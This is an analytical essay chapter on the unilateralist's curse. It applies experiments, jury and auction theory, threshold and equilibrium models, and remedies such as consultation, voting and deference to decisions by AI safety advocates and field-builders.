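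## Experiments on people who can act alone

Nobody knows whether the pause protests did net harm, so we can't tell from them whether the people who started them were too quick to act. In an experiment, researchers can control what each person knows and work out the best choice, so they can count the mistakes. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on unilateral decisions with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847.

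The experimenters looked at cases in which several people share a goal and any one of them can bring about an event, but each has different information about whether the event would serve that goal. Their real-life example is the team that synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon, but it took only one team to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and most want to keep it secret, but one of them mentions it at a conference.

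Some of the experiments gave written scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, all of whom make serious decisions at work. In others, laypeople played economic games. The scenarios had no real consequences for the people reading them. The games gave players something to win, but the problems were artificial. Using both methods makes it less likely that the findings come from a quirk of either one.

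Lewis and colleagues found that people usually act alone too often, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. They also found an opposing tendency that sometimes makes people hold back. The paper has had less scrutiny than a published article, since Lewis (2025) still listed it as a working paper in his March CV.

### The two-box game

The game in the fifth experiment is a simplified version of the decision a field-builder faces. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt it as a computer simulation in July 2025 for a course on modeling. In this version, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one of the boxes, along with the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the clue is right.

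The group opens box A unless even one player chooses box B, in which case the whole group must open B. Box A stands for leaving things alone, and choosing B is like starting an initiative. Before seeing the clue, each player sets an action threshold, which is how strongly the clue must favor B for them to choose it.

A player alone in the game should follow any clue, however weak, and would find the prize about 75% of the time. In a group, a player should need a stronger clue to choose B, and the clue should be stronger still in larger groups. This is because a player's choice matters only if all the others have declined to choose B, and the more players who have declined, the stronger the evidence for A.

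People's thresholds hardly rose with group size. When the prize was one cent, the average threshold in Baldava's approximation of the data was about 76% with three players and 77% with fifty. The table compares simulated results for groups using these thresholds, allowing for variation between people, with results for groups in which everyone uses the best threshold. Because the results are simulated, they are only a rough guide to how the real participants did.

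| Players | Typical threshold | Best threshold | Wrongly open B when the prize is in A (typical / best) | Find the prize (typical / best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 21% / 18% | 80% / 83% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 54% / 10% | 73% / 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 97% / 6% | 51% / 96% |

Groups of three do nearly as well as they could, because people hardly adjust their threshold to the size of the group, and the one they use happens to be about right for three. Groups of ten do slightly worse than one person alone, despite having ten clues. Groups of fifty almost always open B, so they do about as well as they would by tossing a coin. If everyone used the best threshold, adding players would help, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a nearly certain clue.

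Suppose one of ten players has a clue that implies a 76% chance that the prize is in B. A lone player with this clue would have good reason to choose B. But if the other nine have typical thresholds and none of them has chosen B, the chance is only about 5%, because their clues were probably weak or pointed to A. The 76% is correct for the one clue taken alone, so a player who chooses B errs by ignoring the other nine.

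As in the school example, differences between players make the error more likely. If all ten had a threshold of 76%, they would wrongly open B 46% of the time, compared with 54% when some have lower thresholds and others higher ones.

### Ignoring what others know, and avoiding blame

The first tendency Lewis and colleagues describe is that people often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This is close to the naive rule in Bostrom and colleagues' model. People are more cautious than that rule, with an average threshold of 76% rather than the 51% it would imply in the two-box game. But the extra caution isn't enough if it doesn't increase when forty more people can act.

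The second tendency is responsibility aversion. People don't want to be solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to act even when acting looks like the better choice. Lewis and colleagues found that the first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. Responsibility aversion reduces this problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

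Trying to avoid blame doesn't work well as a replacement for considering what others know. In the two-box game, the best threshold depends on how many people can choose B. It doesn't depend on the size of the prize, because a larger prize raises the value of being right about A and about B equally. Yet in Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar increases the average threshold by 4.4 percentage points, much more than adding 47 players does.

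With ten players, the extra caution helps, but far too little. It lowers the chance of wrongly opening B from 54% to 44%, while the best threshold would lower it to 10%. With three players, it lowers that chance from 21% to 16% but raises the chance of missing a prize in B from 19% to 27%, and the group finds the prize slightly less often overall. A player who is the only one able to act loses even more. With a threshold of 80%, they would miss a prize in B 62% of the time, compared with about 25% if they followed every clue.

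It is uncertain whether responsibility for others generally makes people more careful. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reviews experiments in which people choose gambles that also determine somebody else's payment. In Sutter's experiment, participants decided how much to invest in a lottery with a one-in-three chance of a gain, and took more risk when they were responsible for others. Füllbrunn and Luhan used the same task with a different design and found that people took less risk. Three other studies, in which people chose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries, found no significant effect.

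These experiments make responsibility aversion the less secure of the two findings, because the effect changes direction between two versions of the same task. That would also make it an unreliable way for a field to restrain people. The experiments don't contradict Lewis and colleagues, though, because being responsible for another person's money is different from being the one member of a group who caused a bad result.

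### Juries and oil leases

People do sometimes consider what they can infer from others' choices. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, any one juror can impose an acquittal, much as any one player can impose box B. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror whose own evidence suggests innocence therefore has a reason to doubt that evidence, and should sometimes vote to convict anyway.

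Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, each juror has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, and conviction must be unanimous. In theory, a juror with evidence of innocence should vote to convict about 31% of the time in a jury of three, and 65% of the time in a jury of six. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this kind of reasoning with groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under that rule, a large fraction of participants voted against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well.

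The jury result looks more encouraging than the two-box game, but the two are compatible. Both juries were small, and in the two-box game a group of three also behaves almost as it should. The jury rule might also make good reasoning easier. A juror who dislikes being the lone holdout is inclined to vote to convict, and careful thought leads to the same vote. The same dislike of standing out makes a player who wants to choose B more cautious, but in a large group a little extra caution isn't enough.

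Companies bidding for oil leases have done better still. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied US federal auctions of offshore leases and found that the companies' bids were largely consistent with having allowed for the winner's curse. This evidence is in some ways stronger than a laboratory game because it comes from real auctions with a great deal of money at stake. But a company that drills a dry hole, like the winner of the jar of coins, finds out that it bid too much, and it may go out of business if it keeps making this mistake. A group that runs a harmful school program may not find out about the harm, and it can keep its funding if the pupils seemed to enjoy the talk.

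Without that kind of discipline, people could go wrong for at least two reasons. Louis (2025) separated these in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* by testing the same participants in different conditions. Some people have trouble reasoning about a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as having won an auction. Others fail to recognize that what people do depends on what they know. Many participants made only the first mistake, and a similar share made the second.

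A field-builder about to launch a campaign may never have asked what it would mean if nobody else were willing to launch it, and a reminder to ask might be enough. Another may have already asked and concluded that everyone else is busy or timid. The same reminder would do little for that person, who would need to find out why the others had held back.

### From the laboratory to field-building

The players in the two-box game can't compare clues, whereas most field-builders could send a few messages before they start. The results therefore apply to field-builders only to the extent that they don't ask others, or ask only people who are likely to agree. The donors who paid for projects that the Long-Term Future Fund had already rejected didn't contact the fund first. But P. asked for objections to emailing Terence Tao, and in the end decided against it. Neither these cases nor the experiments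 can show how often field-builders consult others before acting.

Field-builders also have to guess how many others could act. If people hardly adjust when they know that the group has grown from three to fifty, a founder who has never counted the other possible founders is unlikely to adjust more. Founders also look for gaps in the field, and a gap can make an idea seem more valuable. That makes sense if nobody else has thought of the idea, but the gap would look the same from the outside if ten groups had considered it and decided against it, which would be a reason for doubt.

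However, the game exaggerates how much a founder can learn from other people's inaction. Its players get independent clues, and they decline only because a clue was too weak or pointed to A. When real groups share sources or decline for lack of staff, the best threshold for acting is lower. A founder who acts on a fairly strong but uncertain judgment may therefore be making a smaller mistake than the table suggests, or none.

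Responsibility aversion probably carries over to field-building less well than the tendency to ignore what others know. It should be strongest where few people can act and everyone would know who did, as when a well-known researcher approaches a head of government. It should be weaker for a cheap outreach project that any of several hundred people could start, which is where the curse is strongest. Responsibility aversion also depends on what people think will happen if they do nothing. In the game, box A is as likely to be right as box B, and nobody has to choose it. But a PauseAI volunteer who believes that AI companies are on course to kill everyone may feel more responsible for keeping quiet than for a protest that goes badly, so fear of blame could lead them to act.

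The experimenters also decided who could act, whereas field-builders choose themselves. If the people able to launch a campaign are more confident than average, because the doubters never prepared for one, they will act when they shouldn't even more often than the participants did. The sample of AI researchers has the same problem, because most AI researchers have never tried to start a campaign or an organization.

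## Correcting one's own judgment before acting

Large groups in the two-box game could have done much better by setting higher thresholds, even without comparing clues. A founder who can't consult anyone can make the same kind of correction by judging an initiative as if nobody else would start it.

Careful bidders already reason like this. In the jar example, the person who guesses $26 doesn't know the other four guesses, but does know that winning would mean all four were lower. They should therefore ask what a jar is worth on average when $26 is the highest of five guesses, and bid no more than that. Economists call this bid shading.

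Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to people who can act alone. Under their principle of conformity, these actors should lower their chance of acting alone by enough to remove the curse. One way to do this is a version of bid shading. An actor estimates the initiative's value as usual, then considers when their choice would make a difference. It would do so only if nobody else would start the initiative, and in that case the others probably had lower estimates, which is a reason for the actor to lower theirs.

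### How high to set the threshold

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting on an idea in a simple case. The true values of ideas and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. All the actors know this and use the same threshold. A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. The same method gives about 1.5 for ten.

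Suppose one of two founders estimates the value of the school program at +0.5. Even a lone founder with that estimate should expect a true value of only +0.25, because in this model half of a high estimate is error on average. If the second founder would decline, their estimate must be below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to just under zero. The first founder should therefore decline too, even without consulting the second.

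The table shows what happens to a harmful program (true value −1) and a good one (true value +1) when everyone follows the naive rule and when everyone uses the best threshold.

| Actors | Best threshold | Harmful program starts (naive / best) | Nobody starts the good program (naive / best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% / 12% | 3% / 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.9% / 9% | under 0.1% / 6% |
| 10 | about 1.5 | 82% / 6% | almost zero / 3% |

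The higher threshold prevents most of the harm and rarely stops a program as good as +1. Its main drawback is that it stops more modestly good programs. With ten actors, the chance that nobody starts a program with a true value of +0.5 is almost one in five, whereas under the naive rule somebody would nearly always start it.

These thresholds assume that the other actors are careful too. If one of two founders follows the naive rule, the other needs an estimate of about 0.84 instead of 0.54 to act. This is because a naive founder declines only when their estimate is below zero, which is stronger evidence against the program than an estimate below 0.54. If nine naive founders would all decline, even an estimate of +4 wouldn't be enough for the tenth to act.

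One careful founder can't protect the field from nine naive ones. If the tenth founder never starts the harmful school program, the chance that somebody does falls only from 82% to 79%. The correction is still right for that founder, since it prevents harm when none of the other nine would start the program. But most of the improvement in the table comes from everyone making the correction.

The thresholds also depend on the average value of ideas. If the average idea had a true value of +1 instead of zero, a lone actor could act on any estimate above −1, because a mildly discouraging estimate of a usually good kind of project is probably too pessimistic. With ten actors, the best threshold would fall much less, from about 1.5 to about 1.2. The argument that outreach nearly always helps, and so needs no caution, is therefore a good one for a founder who is alone in a new country, but a weak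 one where nine other groups have looked at the same idea and none would go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can use this method as it stands. It requires a lot of calculation, and the value of a real project is rarely given as a single number. An actor also has to know or estimate how many others could act, and participants in the two-box game barely took that number into account even when the experimenters told them what it was. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests simpler adjustments for an actor who can't consult others, such as requiring more confidence or a larger expected benefit than usual, or being less willing to take risks. It acknowledges that these suggestions give little guidance on how much to adjust.

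A founder can use the model to estimate roughly how large a program's predicted benefit should be before going ahead. Suppose the founder predicts how many capable people the program will bring into the field, minus those it will put off. If such predictions are typically wrong by 20 people, and ten groups could run the program, the founder should go ahead only if the prediction is at least 30. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but a predicted gain of five people is clearly too small.

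### Why fully rational actors still make mistakes

The threshold calculation finds the best rule for a whole group. Game theorists instead ask what a rational individual would do, given that everyone else is rational too. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) did this for juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. They showed that the unanimity rule can make juries likely to convict the innocent as well as to acquit the guilty, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

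*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies their analysis to the curse. One juror can impose an acquittal, just as one actor can start an initiative. Failing to start a good initiative is therefore like convicting an innocent defendant, and starting a harmful initiative is like acquitting a guilty defendant.

Suppose 15 groups could each run the school program, which is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each group has a private clue that is right 75% of the time, and running a harmful program is as bad as failing to run a good one. Under the naive rule, every group with a favorable clue goes ahead.

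A group with a favorable clue is decisive only if none of the other 14 would act. If those 14 follow the naive rule, they must all have unfavorable clues. One of these cancels out the group's own clue, and the remaining 13 each triple the odds that the program is harmful, bringing them to about 1.6 million to one. The group would do better to do nothing, so the naive rule is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

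"Never act" isn't an equilibrium either. If the other 14 groups would stay out whatever their clues, their inaction is no evidence about the program. A group with a favorable clue then has only that clue to go on, and since it is right 75% of the time, the group should go ahead. Never acting would be an equilibrium if a harmful program did, say, four times as much damage as missing a good one, because a group would then want to be more than 80% sure the program was good, and a single favorable clue couldn't make it that sure.

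The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Groups with an unfavorable clue do nothing, and groups with a favorable one act about 15% of the time. At this rate, the chance that the other 14 groups all stay out is 20% if the program is good and 60% if it is harmful. Their inaction is three times as likely if the program is harmful, which exactly offsets the evidence from a favorable clue. A group with a favorable clue therefore expects to do equally well by acting or waiting, so it is willing to leave the choice to chance.

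With 15 groups behaving like this, the chance that at least one starts a harmful program is 43%, compared with 99% under the naive rule. The chance that none starts a good one is 18%. As the number of groups grows, the chances under the correction level off at about 42% and 19%. So the correction keeps a harmful program from becoming almost certain in a large field, but the risk is still substantial.

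Adding more groups doesn't help, even if they are all rational. A single group makes the wrong choice 25% of the time. At equilibrium, three groups get the wrong outcome 27% of the time, 15 groups 30%, and a very large number 31%. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Together the groups have plenty of evidence, but they can hardly combine it if they can't talk to each other.

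The results change a lot with the assumptions. If clues were right 90% of the time, a very large number of groups would start harmful programs 24% of the time and miss good ones 8% of the time. If clues were right 75% of the time but harm was one and a half times as bad as a missed opportunity, the figures would be 29% and 35%. Giving more weight to harm makes groups less likely to start harmful programs but considerably more likely to miss good ones.

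In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) connects this analysis with the search for a best group rule. He considers actors who have the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence, and can't communicate. He proves that the best strategy they could all share is also a Nash equilibrium, so if everyone else follows it, a person who cares only about the common good has no reason to depart from it.

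When the strategy involves chance, however, Armstrong shows that one actor can also change their own probabilities without making the expected result worse. One of the 15 groups could act on every favorable clue with no loss on average. If all 15 did this, they would be back to the naive rule. A norm of acting 15% of the time would be fragile, because no single group has a reason to follow it exactly.

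Armstrong adds that actors could plausibly do better if they had different roles. In the example, if one group decided about the school program and the other 14 stayed out, the field would make the wrong choice 25% of the time instead of 30%. But the groups would have to know in advance which one would decide, and a newcomer who hadn't heard of the arrangement could disrupt it.

In practice, founders don't need to toss coins. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) shows that randomizing is an artifact of allowing only two possible clues. If evidence comes in many degrees of strength, each person typically uses a cutoff, as in the threshold model, and is indifferent only when their evidence falls exactly on it. A founder who is strongly in favor of the school program goes ahead, but being mildly in favor isn't enough.

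They also show that if nobody can ever be almost certain, requiring unanimity leaves some chance of error however large the group is. In one of their examples, neither the chance of convicting an innocent defendant nor the chance of acquitting a guilty one changes with the size of the jury. Large groups can do better in the two-box game because some of its clues are almost certain to be right, but field-building is probably closer to the jury. A larger field is more likely to include somebody with excellent evidence about a school program, such as a former head teacher, but even a head teacher can't be nearly certain how parents across the country will react.

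*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* mentions that reasoning from the decisive case may need qualifying if people's actions make a difference only together, and if one person's choice is evidence of what others will choose. For example, ten small protests might change a minister's mind although no single one would. If each organizer correctly concluded that their own protest would make no difference, all ten would stay at home. The organizers may also reason so similarly that each one's decision to go ahead is a sign that the others will too. The method is therefore safer for a leaked document or a national launch, where a single action has most of the effect, than for a movement that needs many contributions.

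### What it means that nobody has started

So far the others' inaction has been hypothetical, but a founder often knows that nobody has tried an idea that has been around for some time. How much this counts against the idea depends on whether anyone else considered it.

Suppose the school program is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each person who considers it judges it correctly 84% of the time, as in the earlier example. A founder who judges it good has reason to think there is an 84% chance that it is. Then the founder remembers that ten peers could have started it and none did. If all ten considered it separately and would have acted on a favorable judgment, their inaction would be about 18 million times as likely for a harmful program as for a good one. The founder's own opinion would carry almost no weight against that evidence.

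But if each peer had only a 10% chance of having considered it, the odds that the program is good only halve, from 5.3:1 to about 2.6:1. That is a 72% chance, so going ahead still looks reasonable.

| Chance that each of ten peers considered the program | Chance that it is good, given the founder's favorable judgment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | less than one in a million |

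The tipping point is surprisingly low, at about 22%, and a founder is unlikely to know whether the true figure is 10% or 30%. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends asking how confident one should be that others haven't already had the idea and, if they have, why none of them seems to have acted on it. The table shows why these are good questions. Finding out whether the idea is new might take only an afternoon, and could matter more than spending a week improving the plan.

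People probably give too little weight to the evidence when several peers quietly decline to act. Piccione and Rubinstein write in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to recognize that two weak signs of a rare event together make strong evidence for it. A founder might similarly dismiss the inaction of each of ten peers as weak evidence, without considering how strong the evidence is when combined.

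There are also good reasons to give inaction less weight. Someone may like an idea but have no staff to carry it out. If each peer had a 50% chance of considering the school program, and would have acted on a favorable judgment only half the time, the effect is the same as if each had a 25% chance of considering it and would always have acted on a favorable judgment. The program then has a 43% chance of being good, instead of 5%. Peers may also have relied on the same source. If all ten followed one critical essay, whose author judges as accurately as the founder, the author's opinion and the founder's cancel out, leaving a 50% chance.

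Colbourn's fellowship for eminent scientists is one of the few cases in this field where we know others heard about the idea and didn't take it up. Their inaction is much better evidence than silence about an idea nobody had mentioned. It is still weaker than one would infer from the last row of the table, because some may have lacked time or money, and many may have shared a general aversion to risk.

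Even complete silence about an idea can have an innocent explanation. An outsider reading P.'s draft email might have assumed that nobody well placed wanted to approach Terence Tao, when somebody was about to. Others may have tried an idea privately and never reported the result. In that case, the founder should want to know how it went rather than why nobody was interested.

How much others' inaction reveals also depends on how they decide. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) analyzes two players who gather evidence privately before choosing between a safe action and a risky one, both irreversible. In one version, each player sees immediately when the other acts, so inaction is also informative. A player who stops gathering evidence only after finding something conclusive reveals what they found by acting, while one who sometimes stops at random reveals less. In field-building,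 if a group that launches whatever it likes hasn't launched a project, that is evidence against the project, but a group that studies every project for two years may still be studying it.

A founder shouldn't count the same evidence twice, though. Someone who has raised their threshold for acting on the assumption that nobody else would act has already taken the others' probable doubts into account. Seeing later that nobody has acted is mostly the same information. It adds something new only if it shows that the others actually considered the idea, or that they had longer to act on it than the founder had assumed.

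### Moving first and waiting

Sometimes everyone agrees that an initiative should happen but disagrees about when. The curse then makes it happen too early, because whoever favors the earliest date can start it alone.

Suppose ten groups are each judging the best year for a national campaign, and a typical error is one year in either direction. If each launches on the date it thinks best, the first launch will come about a year and a half too early on average. With two groups it would come about seven months early, and with fifty groups, more than two years early. If all ten groups waited a year and a half past their preferred dates, the first launch would come at about the right time on average. If only one group waits, the first launch comes less than three weeks later on average, because the other nine still launch on their preferred dates.

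*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the decisive case to the choice of when to start a campaign. If a group starts well before anyone else would have, that is evidence that it started too soon, and the earlier the date, the stronger the evidence. So a group that conditions on being the one to start should lean toward a later date, closer to when it expects others to be ready.

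By this reasoning, PauseAI's protests in 2023 were probably early. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published two years later, and employees of the AI companies signed their letter the year after that. But the three projects differed, and the later ones may have benefited from the earlier ones. Starting early is also less of a mistake if people think there is little time left, since someone who expects dangerous AI within three years can't follow a rule that requires waiting four.

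Waiting is most valuable when a step is hard to reverse. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing 2 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 2 units of harm. Launching now has an expected value of +0.4. Suppose also that a year of small trials would show whether the campaign is good or harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a good campaign from 2 to 1.5. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1.5 = +0.9, because the group can drop the campaign if the trials go badly.

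If the group could instead call off a bad campaign quickly, losing only 0.5 units in total, launching now would be worth (0.6 × 2) − (0.4 × 0.5) = +1.0, slightly better than waiting. A reading group or a pilot course in one school is like this second case, while a slogan that millions of people will remember is like the earlier one. Todd thinks the first Chinese translations were also like the earlier case.

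In both cases the benefit of waiting comes from what the group expects to learn. A founder who postpones a campaign for a year without running trials or seeking new evidence will face the same decision with less time.

People can also wait too long to act. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of how people learn from one another's choices, describes a model in which each person can irreversibly adopt or reject a project, or put off the decision. Those who wait can learn from whoever moves first, but the first mover gets no reward for providing that information, so everyone may wait longer than is best for the group.

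Groups can also wait too long, which is the opposite of the curse, and both problems can occur in the same field. Ten groups may each hope that another will try a small tutoring scheme first and publish the results, and the field learns nothing for years. The first group to launch a national campaign also provides information, but it commits all the others to the consequences. Groups are therefore more likely to wait too long on cheap, local projects and to start too early on conspicuous ones that affect everyone.

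A group that waits also keeps its options open only until another group acts. If each of nine other groups has a 10% chance of launching the campaign in a given year, there is a 61% chance that at least one will do so that year. The group that waited may then have lost the chance to run careful trials, and possibly to do the campaign well. It can't prevent this by improving its own judgment, but it could contact the other nine.

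## Consulting peers, voting and deferring

Even if one group raises its own threshold for acting, any of nine less careful groups can still launch the campaign. Involving other people can do more, because it adds their knowledge or takes the decision away from whoever is most optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues put these remedies under their principle of conformity. Under this principle, people in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to start or block an initiative alone, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They can do this in any of several ways, from asking a colleague's opinion to letting an institution decide.

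Removing the curse is a modest goal because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, letting only the tallest person decide would achieve it. If ten groups could run the harmful school program, this rule would cut the chance that it starts from 82% to 16%, the error rate of a single group. But the field would also miss a good program 16% of the time, and hardly anyone would accept the rule. A better remedy has to draw on more than one person's judgment.

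### Reasons and criticism

The least demanding remedy is to ask other people what they think and why. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a hypothetical organization that wants to make its subject a national political issue but asks its peers first. They all expect the plan to do harm and explain why, so the organization lowers its estimate of the plan's value and drops it. Consultation is a weak remedy because the organization could have ignored them.

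Even so, consulting just a few outsiders helps a lot in the model. Suppose each of the ten groups asks one outsider, who judges the school program independently and as accurately as the group does, and the group then acts on the average of the two estimates. The chance that somebody starts the harmful program falls from 82% to 56%. If each group asks four outsiders, the chance falls to 12%.

Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why sharing information may not be enough. It takes time, and people in a unilateralist situation may not know who the others are. Sometimes telling people about the initiative is itself the harmful act. For example, a scientist can't ask twenty laboratories whether to publish a dangerous technique without revealing it. People also often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

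A founder can go further and ask people to look for faults in the plan, which is known as red teaming. The critics might check the figures, look for considerations the founder left out, or imagine that the project has failed and work out why. In the earlier digital minds example, ten organizations are each wrong 10% of the time, so the chance of avoiding a bad launch is about 35%. If criticism from each organization's own staff cuts its error rate to 7%, that chance rises to 48%. If criticism from other organizations then cuts the error rate to 3%, the chance rises to 74%.

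These reductions are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured how much red teaming improves decisions in AI safety. The benefit also shrinks as more organizations join. With 35 organizations, each wrong only 3% of the time, the chance of avoiding a bad launch is back to about 34%.

### Why honest people can keep disagreeing

In theory, rational people who know each other's opinions shouldn't disagree. Robert Aumann proved this in 1976 for people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. Their updated probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence, as long as those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. This means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

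The theorem works because disagreement is evidence. Suppose you think a campaign has a 70% chance of helping, and an equally rational colleague who knows your figure still says 30%. The colleague has probably seen something discouraging that you haven't, so you should lower your figure, and the colleague should raise theirs for the same reason. If you keep telling each other your revised figures, you will eventually agree. If all ten groups reached the same estimate in this way, none would be more optimistic than the rest, and the curse would disappear.

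Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice. People have different priors. One founder may start out generally trusting publicity and another generally distrusting it, and the theorem gives neither a reason to defer to the other. It's also hard to make ten groups' honest estimates common knowledge, and people only roughly resemble ideal reasoners.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and then estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, but they would know the answer if they told each other how their coins landed. Two groups could likewise agree that a campaign has an even chance of helping, even though their combined evidence would settle the question. Founders should therefore ask for their peers' reasons as well as their conclusions.

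### Bargaining

People who can't agree on the facts may still be able to make a deal. In another example from the essay on digital minds, one organization wants to start a movement for AI rights, and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, but both would rather see a patient, technical approach than have both campaigns run at once.

Suppose each organization values its own campaign alone at +3, the patient approach at +1, both campaigns together at −2 and the other's campaign alone at −3. Each does better by its own estimate if it launches, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and get −2, although they could have had +1 by agreeing to hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and such an agreement will hold only if each trusts the other to keep it or has something to lose by breaking it.

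A deal can also cover several decisions. For example, a group might give up a risky stunt if others promise to support its next petition. Bargaining works even when people's goals partly conflict, as those of PauseAI and a safety researcher at Anthropic may. But a deal doesn't bind groups that took no part in it, and rewarding people for dropping bad plans could encourage others to threaten bad plans of their own.

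### Votes, real and imagined

Under a majority vote, a group may have to abandon a plan it still believes in. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A group that loses the vote can still believe, and say, that the school program would help, but it doesn't run the program. This is deference in action, whereas epistemic deference would mean adopting the majority's belief as well.

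Rule consequentialists judge rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. They could defend giving up an initiative they sincerely expect to do good, on the grounds that a rule of obeying the vote does more good than one of following their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues add that people with other moral theories could treat the vote as a practical guide, because it helps them act only when an initiative would contribute to the common good.

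One proposal is that anyone in a unilateralist situation should press for a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result, and encourage others to accept it. A vote effectively follows the median estimate, so a wildly optimistic voter has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one. But voting works only if nearly everyone complies. If nine groups vote on the school program and the tenth ignores them, the chance that the harmful program starts is about 16%, nearly all of it due to the tenth group. If three groups ignore the vote, the chance is 41%.

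When a vote is impractical, an actor can instead predict how it would go and act only if they expect a majority to approve. Bostrom and colleagues think this would remove the curse if everyone predicted accurately, and reduce it even if people somewhat overestimate how many others share their views. Suppose each group's guess about the others' typical estimate is halfway between its own estimate and the right answer. A group would then start the harmful school program only if its own estimate was above +1, and the chance that at least one of the ten starts it is 21%. If every group assumes that the others share its own estimate, the chance is 82% again.

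The table compares these remedies for a harmful program (true value −1) and a good one (+1), assuming that everyone judges independently.

| How the ten groups decide | Harmful program starts | Nobody starts the good program |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 82% | almost zero |
| Each averages its estimate with one outsider's | 56% | almost zero |
| Each averages its estimate with four outsiders' | 12% | almost zero |
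| Each acts if it predicts a majority, with guesses halfway right | 21% | almost zero |
| One group, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Nine vote and one ignores the vote | 16% | 0.1% |
| All ten vote and comply | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A vote also needs a precise question. Some of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development had reservations, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the proposed tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. It would be a mistake to count these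 three signatures as votes for a particular law.

### Letting an institution decide

The strongest remedy is to leave the decision to an institution, such as a law or an established custom, that already prevents people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of scientific journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that could easily be misused. The agreement had no legal force, but a scientist rejected by one of these journals would have had fewer others to try.

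People can also create an institution for the purpose. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines for resuming the work. So a voluntary halt can last for months, at least among scientists. It would probably be harder to organize among protesters, who don't need a laboratory or a journal to act.

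If an institution is biased, everyone who defers to it makes the same mistake. National laws may also just move the curse to the level of countries, because the country that views an initiative most favorably will be the one that permits it.

### Who counts as a peer

These remedies work only if founders consult the right people. Philosophers use "epistemic peer" for someone about as well informed as you and about as good at judging the question. Someone can be a peer on one question but not on another. The director of one AI safety advocacy organization complained that the field's funders were talented but included hardly any professional advocates, and would therefore make predictable mistakes about advocacy proposals. The director had often deferred to the organization's own specialists in government and media relations. A researcher's doubts about a lobbying plan probably deserve less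 weight than such a specialist's.

The people able to start an initiative are fairly easy to identify, but a vote among only them can be badly skewed. Suppose 30 people once considered the harmful school program. About five wrongly thought it was good and recruited speakers, while the rest lost interest. Years later, only those who recruited speakers could run the program, and they would approve it unanimously. The vote should therefore also include people who can't act because they rejected the idea.

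Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the initiative, or to everyone it affects. They imagine a case where two of the three people who could act are in favor, but nearly all of the millions affected are against. Conversely, policy staff who value their meetings with officials might vote against a street protest that much of the public would support. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, though that choice could easily decide the result.

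There is also a case for denying a vote to some people who can act. A group that intends to go ahead whatever the result can use its vote to restrain the others without giving up anything itself. Excluding the group seems fair and gives it a reason to cooperate. But its judgment may be as good as anyone else's, so the others could still ask for its opinion.

A founder also has to decide how to count peers who have never considered the idea. Suppose the school program is equally likely to be good or harmful, and anyone who studies it judges it correctly 84% of the time. The founder favors it and asks ten peers. Two have studied it and approve, one has studied it and objects, and seven have never thought about it. Ignoring the seven gives odds of about 28 to 1 that the program is good, while counting them as considered objections gives odds of about 4,200 to 1 that it is harmful.

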